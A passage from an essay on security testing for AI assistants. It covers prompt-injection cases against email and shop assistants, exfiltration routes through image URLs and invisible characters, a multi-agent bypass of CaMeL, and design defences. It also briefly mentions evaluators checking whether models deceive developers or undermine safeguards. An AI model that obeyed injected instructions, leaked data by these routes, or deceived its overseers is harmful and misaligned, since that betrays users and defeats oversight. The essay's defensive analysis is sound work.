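| Speed after a change | Minutes to a day | Unpredictable | Usually weeks, including scoping and the report |

Human testers and automated tests are better value for different work. If a tester charges £1,000 a day, eight days cost £8,000. At 5p a conversation, the same money would buy 160,000 automated attempts. But a person with access to the source code might see in an afternoon that the £50 limit exists only in the system prompt, which no number of fraudulent receipts would reveal directly. Automated attempts are better value for checking that the limit still works after each of the next hundred changes.

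Automated testing and hired testing work best when each builds on the other. The hired testers should receive the automated results before they start, so they don't spend paid days repeating attacks the shop runs every night. They should leave their own attacks as scripts that the shop's developers can run.

Automated tests also don't show when the shop needs human testers again, since all of them may pass after a change that gives attackers something new to steal. The shop can decide by looking at what changed. If a developer rewords the system prompt, rerunning the automated tests is probably enough. If the assistant can now change delivery addresses, nobody has yet examined how a thief could exploit that, so the shop should pay a person to do so before customers can use the feature.

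## What can a review of the architecture show that testing cannot?

Penetration testers try an attack to see whether it works, whereas people who review a product's architecture assume that it will. They assume the model follows every instruction in its input, including an attacker's, and work out what the attacker could then reach. David C of the NCSC similarly describes the impact of a prompt injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools.

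This assumption makes the work finite. An assistant may have only a dozen tools, and a reviewer can write down what each one can do, whereas nobody can list every possible wording of an injection. The findings also still apply when the provider releases a new model, as long as the tools and permissions don't change.

### Tracing the routes

This work is usually called threat modelling. Trail of Bits, which drew up a threat model before it attacked Comet, has a general method called TRAIL. The reviewers list the system's parts and draw a trust boundary wherever a security control stands, or should stand, between two of them (Trail of Bits, 2025). They group the parts that share boundaries into zones. Then, for each connection that crosses a boundary, they ask which people could misuse it, from an outsider to an employee. Checking every pairing of person and connection makes it harder to overlook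 one.

For a product built on a language model, the reviewers need to record a few more things:

- the assets, meaning whatever an attacker might want to steal, change or destroy
- every place where text from outsiders enters the model's input
- the permissions behind each tool, including any that the product never uses
- each path from an outsider's text to private data or to an action

Some findings from an architecture review need no further investigation. Trail of Bits reviewed Linkerd, which manages traffic between programs, and found that its web dashboard had no access controls. Anyone who learned the dashboard's network address could have used the dashboard to study the system before attacking. Reviewers can find a gap like this by asking what protects each connection.

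### An assistant that reads the mail

An accountant might have an AI assistant that reads incoming email, can search the whole mailbox and can send messages. Testers send it 300 emails with hidden instructions to forward clients' tax records to an outside address, and it ignores the instructions every time. By the 3/n rule, similar emails might still succeed up to 1% of the time. The accountant has learned how the current model handles those 300 emails, but not how much damage a successful one would do.

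A reviewer could work that out in an afternoon without sending an email. Anyone who knows the accountant's address can put text in front of the model. The model can read every message, including tax records and password-reset links, and can write to any address. Only the model's own judgement prevents a stranger from using that access. One successful email could give an attacker everything in the mailbox and any other account whose password can be reset by email. By checking the assistant's login, the reviewer would also find that it can delete messages, which none of its features require.

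| What the sender of an email could make the assistant do | Possible damage | A change that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox and send the results to a new address | Theft of any message | The sending code refuses addresses the accountant has not approved |
| Write to a client | A false request for payment in the accountant's name | The assistant can only write drafts, which the accountant sends |
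| Delete a message | A bank's fraud warning disappears | Remove the permission to delete |
| Put private text into the web address of an image in its reply | Theft when the accountant's screen loads the image | The screen loads no images from the assistant's replies |
| Write a false summary | The accountant misses a tax deadline | No change of permissions; the accountant has to read important messages |

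The change in the first row works whatever the model does. An injection may still cause the model to try to write to the attacker, but the sending code checks the address against a list and blocks the message, and no wording in an email can change that check. The accountant can therefore decide whether this risk is acceptable without knowing how often the model follows instructions from strangers.

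Each change blocks only the route of attack it was designed for. The approved addresses include clients' addresses, so the first change would not stop a client from receiving a false request for payment. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about an office assistant that may email only colleagues. The restriction would keep data inside the company, but an attacker could still have the assistant ask a colleague to ignore a security alert.

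### The NCSC's argument and the case for the SQL comparison

David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have a complete cure, so waiting for a model that never obeys strangers may not help the accountant. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer privileges tricks it into misusing its own. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". Developers can only reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If a business can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for the job.

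David C objects to comparing prompt injection with SQL injection because the comparison leads developers to expect a cure, but he also sees a warning in the history of SQL injection. Most websites that used databases had no protection when attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. Companies that add language models to everything before redesigning their products could face a similar decade of breaches.

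Narisetty and colleagues do place prompt injection in the same family as SQL injection, though they do not present this as a reply to the NCSC. They draw a different lesson from the history of SQL injection. Parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately, replaced filters meant to recognise malicious queries. Narisetty and colleagues agree that nobody can make this separation inside a model, since ordinary language has no grammar that marks some words as commands and others as data. They conclude that developers must build the separation around the model.

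The two sides therefore agree about what to build, though they disagree about the analogy. David C fears that developers who hear "SQL injection" will look for a patch to the model, and those who do will be disappointed. But the analogy can lead developers who remember how parameterised queries work towards a safer design. David C also wants ordinary code to limit the system's actions, and repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can email the accountant but can't search the mailbox, so the assistant shouldn't be able to search it while reading a stranger's email.

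### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two short rules let a developer spot the worst designs without a full review. The first comes from Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent all three of the following: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. The accountant's assistant has all three. An attacker needs all of them to steal data, so removing any one prevents the theft.

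The route by which stolen data leaves is usually the easiest to remove, although it can take many forms, including any web request, an image or a link the user might click. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated such thefts, and writes that the vendors fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by blocking that route.

OpenAI has since made this an option in ChatGPT called Lockdown Mode, in which the assistant browses only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request can carry data to an attacker (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*). The mode also switches some features off entirely where OpenAI can't give strong guarantees. OpenAI says most users don't need it. Willison (2026) approves of the design but points out that it implies the default settings don't provide robust protection against someone determined to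 steal data.

The trifecta is about stolen data, so it doesn't cover the online shop, where a customer who gets an undeserved refund has stolen money and no data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It says that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

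An agent that needs all three should not act without supervision, such as a person approving its actions. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse injections.

Meta's own example is an email assistant. Developers can make it safe by letting it read mail only from trusted senders, running it in a test environment with no private data, or letting it write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. Only the last would suit the accountant. The first would block mail from new clients, who are strangers at first, and would not help if a thief had taken over a trusted sender's account.

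A reviewer can also count too few properties. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and sends replies, but can't search the mailbox, might seem to have only properties A and C. It could still send fraudulent messages to every client from the accountant's real address. A careful reviewer would count that address as a sensitive system, which gives the assistant all three properties. Meta says the rule supplements older principles, such as granting only necessary permissions, and warns that a design that satisfies the rule can still fail if the user confirms a warning without reading it.

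That weakness affects every design that relies on approval. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the 93% doesn't show how often users would approve an attack. But the finding is a reason to ask for approval rarely. If the accountant's assistant sends forty messages a day and three go to new addresses, the accountant is more likely to read the requests if the assistant asks only about those three.

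### Six designs for agents

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so they propose six designs that restrict what an agent can do.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
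| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A user can make it pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any outside text | Change the content of an action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and may return only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the attacker's own document wrongly classified |
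| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Change what the second model returns, such as an address |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and uses other models to process outside text | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's message before the model writes its final answer | Influence whatever the model looked up before the deletion |

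The designs suit some requests better than others. If the accountant asks the assistant to notify regular contacts about a holiday, the assistant can plan every step in advance, and no incoming email needs to affect the plan. A request such as "Reply to this email with the information the sender wants" is harder to protect. The assistant can still fix its plan in advance (read the email, search the mailbox, write a reply), but hidden text in the email could influence what it searches for and what it puts in the reply. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that the reply could contain stolen information encoded in invisible characters, which even a vigilant user might miss when checking the draft.

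### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a working system based on the code-then-execute design, and described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

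1. A planning model, which sees the user's request but not the email, writes a short program. The program fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends him the reminder.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The planning model never sees the email or the address.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It attaches tags to each value that record where the value came from and who may read it. Since the address came from an email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted.
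4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. In this case, it may always fetch email, but it may send only to an address the user trusts. For any other address, it asks the user.

If the email contains an order to forward the whole mailbox, the second model may well be fooled, but it can only return an address. The program has no step that searches the mailbox, and nothing in the email can add one. If the second model returns the attacker's address instead of Bob's, the policy check catches it. Willison's earlier dual-LLM design had no such check and would have sent the reminder to the attacker, as CaMeL's designers pointed out.

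### The guarantee and its gaps

The guarantee, as stated in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), is that only the user's request and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions, determine the possible sequences of tool calls, and that the interpreter enforces the policies on every call. Programmers call the first property control-flow integrity. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a related theorem for a mathematical model of such agents: changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value the system treats as trusted. In Willison's example, the sender of the email can't change the reminder's subject or text but can change the address, so the address needs a policy.

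The guarantee has several gaps:

- **Choices within the plan.** If the program forwards overdue invoices to a debt collector and files the others, the sender of an invoice can influence which happens.
- **Misleading text.** A false summary involves no forbidden action, and CaMeL's designers explicitly leave this kind of harm out.
- **Side channels.** These leak information indirectly. If a program visits a web page only when a private email mentions a merger, the owner of the page learns about the merger without receiving a word of the email. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the designers demonstrated two working side channels against their own system.
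- **The user's own request.** The planning model trusts it, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website has put the attacker's words where CaMeL doesn't look for them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another gap when agents work together. They gave three agents CaMeL's protection, one to coordinate the work, one to read a database and one to send messages. The user asked them to send a colleague, Julie, a summary of job applicants, and the researchers hid an instruction in the database to email the data elsewhere. The coordinator and the database agent correctly treated the instruction as untrusted data. But the coordinator then included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which trusted the whole request as if a user had written it. The messaging agent messaged Julie and also emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

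The researchers repaired the design by giving each agent two separate inputs, one for trusted instructions and one for data that the receiving agent's planner can't read. They then tested three versions of a multi-agent system: without CaMeL, with CaMeL in each agent separately, and with the repaired design. When the agents ran on GPT-5.5, no attack succeeded against any of the three versions in 949 attempts.

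A buyer with only those test results would have no reason to prefer one version over another. But the first version relied entirely on the model, the second had a hole that the researchers had already exploited with an older model, and only the third had closed that hole. These differences will matter a great deal if somebody finds an injection that fools GPT-5.5. Reviewers could have seen the differences in advance by following the data from one agent to the next.

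### The cost in completed tasks

A fixed plan makes an agent less flexible, so it completes fewer tasks. Narisetty and colleagues cite figures from CaMeL's designers showing that it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It also used about 2.8 times as much text, which raises the cost of running it.

Other researchers have measured a greater loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. On a different benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

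The results vary partly because the models and set-ups differ. CaMeL's planner writes its program before it sees any tool output, so it needs to know the format of each tool's output in advance. AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions don't include this, and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it. Researchers promoting a rival system also have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully. The loss is smaller with the stronger models, which suggests that it will shrink as models improve, but a company should measure it on its own tasks before committing.

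Several newer systems try to preserve more of the agent's usefulness. *Kairos* (2026) cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% and completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the undefended agent. In the same comparison, CaMeL completed fewer than half. A company choosing between them would have to decide whether it can accept a 2.7% attack success rate. That figure came from a benchmark and might be higher against an adaptive attacker.

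*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) keeps CaMeL but adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. CaMeL's policies examine one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the order of events, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeLoT translates the plan into a diagram of every state it could pass through, and a program called a model checker looks for a path that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the planner receives the path as feedback and tries again. The diagram is a simplification, so CaMeLoT will sometimes reject a safe plan.

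FLOWSH, from Kim and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, applies similar labels to agents that type commands into a computer. Each file's label lists the people who may read it, and anything made from two files may go only to people who may read both. On office work, FLOWSH asked for approval 5.8 times less often per completed task than a permissive set-up that asked whenever it couldn't guarantee safety, but it completed 7.9 percentage points fewer tasks.

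These labels would help protect the accountant from a dishonest client whose address is already on the approved list. Only the accountant and Ms Ahmed may read Ms Ahmed's tax records, so the software would refuse to send Mr Brown anything based on them, however he worded his email. But somebody first has to label every message in the mailbox correctly.

### Where a review goes wrong

A label can be wrong from the start. Narisetty and colleagues expect such systems to fail here in practice, because every later decision depends on the labels. One system, FIDES, treats data with a missing label as trusted, so a programmer who forgets a label can cause it to trust an attacker's data. Policies can also be wrong. If the accountant approves every address at a large client's company, one dishonest employee there is enough to defeat the policy.

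Reviewers also work from the intended design, which the code may not match. The diagram may show that the sending code checks every recipient, while the code checks only the "To" line and ignores blind copies. Trail of Bits' *Continuous TRAIL* (2025) tells clients to confirm that the code and settings enforce the controls in the design.

Even an accurate review goes out of date. For example, a developer might let the assistant save attachments to a shared folder, which seems harmless because saving a file sends no email. If outsiders can open the folder, the assistant has a new way to leak the mailbox. Trail of Bits advises updating the threat model whenever a change adds a component, a type of user or a connection across a trust boundary, and making the update a condition of accepting the change. Permissions need their own regular check, because an administrator can quickly widen them without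 changing the code.

Some harm is still possible even if the design, the code and the labels are all correct, because many useful tasks require an agent to act on what a stranger wrote. If the assistant adds meetings to the accountant's calendar when people request them by email, a stranger can fill the accountant's week with false appointments, using only actions the accountant wanted the assistant to take. Narisetty and colleagues call tasks like this the deepest open problem for these defences. The usual answer is to ask the user for approval, which has weaknesses of its own.

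### Testing the boundaries

Penetration testers can check for many of these errors, and a review makes their work more efficient by giving them specific claims to disprove. Trail of Bits suggests doing the threat model first and using it to choose what to test. OWASP adds that testers should confirm each control works in normal use before attacking it. Otherwise they can't tell a control that failed under attack from one that never worked.

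As with the shop's refund service, testers can test the reviewers' assumption directly by bypassing the model and making the tool calls themselves. Kim and colleagues did something similar in 19 attack cases, where they let the attacker fully control the model's output after an injection. No attack succeeded. The number of cases is small, but the result doesn't depend on how persuasive the injections were.

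For the accountant's assistant, the testers might try the following:

- Send a message to an unapproved address as the main recipient, a copy, a blind copy and the reply address.
- Use the assistant to add an address to the approved list.
- Look for ways out that the diagram omits, such as calendar invitations, shared folders and rules that forward mail automatically.
- Compare the login's real permissions with the reviewer's list. If the email service's permission to write drafts also allows sending, only the assistant's own code prevents it from sending.
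- Put invisible characters in a draft and see whether the approval screen reveals them.

Most of these attempts take a few minutes, and a successful one points to a particular mistake in the code, the settings or the diagram. If the blind copy goes through, the developer adds one check and the testers try again.

Testing with hidden instructions is still useful afterwards, because restricting the assistant's permissions can't stop it from writing a false summary. The testers could rewrite the hidden instructions in the 300 emails to tell the assistant to leave out a tax deadline rather than steal records, then count how often the deadline is missing from the summary.

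## Who relies on the report, and what may it claim?

Suppose the shop starts selling its assistant to other retailers. The retailers want proof that somebody has tested it before they connect it to their own order and refund systems. The shop has a forty-page report from its testers, but it sends the retailers a one-page letter.

Several other groups may rely on the same test, and each tends to draw a different conclusion from it. The shop's developers read the full findings to learn what to repair. They can easily assume that any part of the product without a finding is secure, even if the testers never attacked it.

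Directors usually read only the summary and may assume that the reported flaws were then repaired. Cobalt's 2026 survey of 450 security professionals suggests that many executives are too optimistic about repairs. In the survey, 57% of senior executives believed that their organisation consistently met its repair deadlines, but only 15% of security practitioners agreed (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report*).

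Customers want to know whether they can safely use the product, and many never ask for evidence. In the same survey, 86% of organisations deployed vendors' tools without proof of security testing, although 75% ranked third-party software as a top risk. Cobalt sells penetration tests, so it gains if more customers demand proof. The 86% figure isn't specific to AI products, and it includes both companies that never ask and those that sometimes forget. But even if the true share were half as large, many companies would be using products without knowing whether anyone had tested them.

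An insurer may ask whether the shop has a penetration test every year. The shop can truthfully answer yes even if the testers looked only at its website, and the insurer may then price the policy as if they had also examined the refund tool.

A regulator may take a report as a sign that the company was careful, but after a theft the same report is evidence of what the company knew. If the company learned of a serious flaw in March and a thief used it in September, having the report could hurt the company more than having none. A nervous company therefore has a reason to prefer tests that find little.

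### From forty pages to one line

The full report explains how to exploit weaknesses that the shop may not have fixed, and sending it to fifty retailers would make a leak more likely. Testing firms therefore write a short summary for outsiders, often called an attestation letter.

Suppose the testers spent eight days in March on a copy of the assistant and reported two serious findings. The first was that the £50 refund limit existed only in the system prompt, a flaw the shop has since fixed. The second was that the assistant's service account could change any customer's delivery address, which the shop is still working to fix. The testers ran out of time before testing the search index.

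| Document | Wording | What its readers can't learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for directors | "Testers found two serious weaknesses. We have repaired one and are working on the other." | Nobody tested the search index |
| Letter to retailers | "An independent firm tested the assistant in March, using OWASP's list of risks. We have a plan for every serious finding." | One serious flaw is still open, and the model has changed since March |
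| Sales page | "Independently penetration tested" | The date, the firm, the scope and whether the testers found anything |

All of this wording is true, but the line on the sales page would be just as true if the test had found twenty serious flaws. The line can also stay on the page for years.

The shop could be more open without helping attackers. "One serious finding is open" doesn't tell a thief where to look. It might cost the shop a sale to a competitor with a vaguer letter, though, so customers will probably have to ask. They should want a letter that states:

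- the firm, the dates, and the releases of the product and the model that it tested
- the tools, accounts and data sources in scope, and anything the company asked the testers to leave out
- whether the testers attacked the live product or a copy, with the guardrails on or off, and with or without the source code
- the types of attack they tried, with the number of different attacks and the number of tries, and the types they did not try
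- the number of findings at each severity, divided into those repaired and retested, repaired but not retested, accepted as a risk, and still open
- who wrote the letter and whether the company could change it

The vendor should add a signed list of what has changed since the test, because the testing firm won't know. A customer with a large contract can also ask to read the full report under a confidentiality agreement.

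Customers should distrust a letter that calls the product "OWASP compliant", because the OWASP list describes risks and has no pass mark.

### Who pays and who publishes

The company that owns the product usually chooses and pays the testers, sets the scope and decides who sees the report. Testers can still be honest, and most have a reputation to protect. But a firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to lower a severity rating when the client disputes it.

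The client can also mislead people by choosing which report to show. Suppose a product has one serious flaw, and any competent firm has a 20% chance of missing it. If the client hires three firms that work independently, the chance that at least one misses the flaw is 49%, and the client can send its customers that firm's report. Customers should therefore ask for a list of all the tests from the past year.

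AI laboratories have recently begun to experiment with stronger rights for outside assessors, who work inside the company and publish their own conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, were receiving "employee-like access". The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. It can't veto publication, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

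Even without a veto over a report's conclusions, a company can remove much of the evidence for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at the company. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential information from helping other AI developers.

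Readers of that assessment have to take much of it on trust, but they know that they are doing so. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that they redacted nothing important to its conclusions apart from exceptions noted in the text. A retailer who reads the shop's letter can't tell whether anything important was left out.

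OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and their terms differ. Apollo Research describes its terms in some detail in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which gives the size and length of its project, and Transluce describes its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Apollo's publication terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

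| | Usual penetration test | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few people for days or weeks | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Whatever the scope lists | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and records, and some staff | A handful of models, with selected evaluations and transcripts |
| Publication | The client decides | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | A public report, with no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
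| Redactions | The client can withhold everything | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors employee-like access, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access is very narrow and that none of them can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees,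 that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Funding is also a problem. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. Anthropic pays one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that no settled system exists for funding such work. Penetration testing has the same problem on a smaller scale. A customer can at least ask whether the testing firm gets much of its income from the client whose product it tested.

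None of these assessors will test the shop's refund service. They mostly study wider risks, such as whether a model deceives its developers or works against their safeguards. Accenture's work includes testing safeguards, which is closer to product security, but it concerns Anthropic's models, not the products other companies build on them. If a vendor answers a question about its product by pointing to its model provider's assessors, the customer should ask again.

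The shop could still copy some of the terms. Transluce will report which access it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Apollo may not be able to publish something it learns from an employee if OpenAI won't formally confirm it, but it can say that OpenAI declined to do so. A testing contract could give the testers the same right to describe the limits of their work, and an honest client would give up almost nothing by agreeing.

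Good terms don't guarantee that anyone will act on the results. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. A penetration test that starts a week before a fixed launch date has the same weakness.

### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI products and models, but its two main security articles do not require the shop to buy a penetration test. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, which would usually include software that scores job candidates' CVs but would not normally include a refund assistant. It requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and resilience against outsiders who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. It lists threats such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err, but it does not name penetration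 testing. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before sale against measures they have defined in advance, and it also leaves the method open. A provider could therefore rely on a penetration test, other tests, a review of the architecture, or some combination.

These duties do not apply yet because an amending law postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. They will apply from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU product-safety laws.

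Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but only to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including documented adversarial testing. The article doesn't require them to test the shop's product that way. It also requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers that hold it.

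The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for model providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists red teaming as an evaluation method, along with benchmarks and simulations. Signatories also agree to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment or they can't find anyone qualified. A provider that doesn't sign can show compliance by other adequate means.

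The closest match to the shop's situation is *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from the European standards body ETSI. It requires developers to test a system before they release it, and the companies that deploy it, such as the retailers, to test it before they put it into use. It only recommends the measures that would make the test more convincing: using independent testers with relevant skills, sharing the findings with the companies that deploy the system, and testing again after a major update. The standard doesn't prescribe a penetration test.

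So the shop could test the assistant in-house, keep the findings private and still meet the testing requirements. But it would have to tell the retailers about any threat it couldn't resolve, and they would have to tell their users. For a product built on a language model, those threats would surely include prompt injection. The retailers can also make the recommendations binding by writing them into their contracts.

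Customers also often ask for an ISO 42001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, but neither shows that anyone has attacked the AI product. ISO 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation has to define how it checks its AI systems, but it can choose methods other than a penetration test. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant assesses a company's controls, such as how it grants access to data. The SOC 2 criteria list penetration testing, internal audits and certificates as examples of ways a company can evaluate those controls.

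| Rule | Does it require a test? | Does it name a method? | Does it accept other evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | It requires security; Article 9 requires testing | No | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, of the model | Adversarial testing, with no set procedure | Only in addition to the testing |
| Code of practice | Yes, for signatories | It gives several, including red teaming | Yes, within limits |
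| ETSI baseline | Yes | No | Only in addition to a test |
| ISO 42001 | It requires checks that the company defines | No | Yes |
| SOC 2 | No | Penetration testing is one example | Yes |

Schellman's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024) recommends combining a penetration test with ISO 42001 certification to reassure customers. Schellman sells such tests, but the advice is reasonable because a certificate covers how the company works over time, while a test covers what the product does under attack.

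### Does a required test become a formality?

Schellman also says that most clients, when asked about their goals, first answer that they need to satisfy a request for a report. A company with that goal has little reason to pay for more than the cheapest test that produces one. Three days of testing the chat window would satisfy most of these rules as well as eight days of testing the whole product, so a careful testing firm can lose business to a careless one.

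Cobalt's data seem to support this worry. According to Lagonsin, organisations that tested continuously were 4.5 times as likely to repair a critical finding within three days as those that tested only occasionally or for compliance. But organisations that choose continuous testing probably care more about security to begin with, so the figure doesn't show that a requirement makes anyone careless.

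The reply is that even a weak requirement forces somebody to check the product for the first time. Some of the worst flaws in AI products are easy to find. For example, one chatbot offered a tester the first hundred rows of a customer table, a flaw that a mediocre tester could have found in a day.

A rough calculation shows that both sides are partly right. Suppose a law forces the makers of 1,000 untested products to buy a test, and half the products have a serious flaw, roughly the share of CyberCX's tests that found one. Poor tests that catch only 20% of the flawed products will identify 100 of them. The other 900 products will receive clean reports, though 400 of them have a serious flaw. Good tests that catch 80% would identify 400 flawed products and miss 100, which would be among the 600 that receive clean reports.

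Whether the poor tests do more good than harm depends on how customers treat the 400 flawed products with clean reports. If cautious retailers hand over their order records because of a clean letter, the requirement could easily make things worse. If most retailers would have connected the product without any proof, as Cobalt's survey suggests, the letters will create little extra trust and the 100 discoveries are a clear gain. Lawmakers could reduce the harm by requiring any company that advertises a test to publish the test's scope and date, the version tested and the number of serious findings still open. Customers could then see which vendors had paid for only a three-day test of a chat window, though the testing wouldn't improve.
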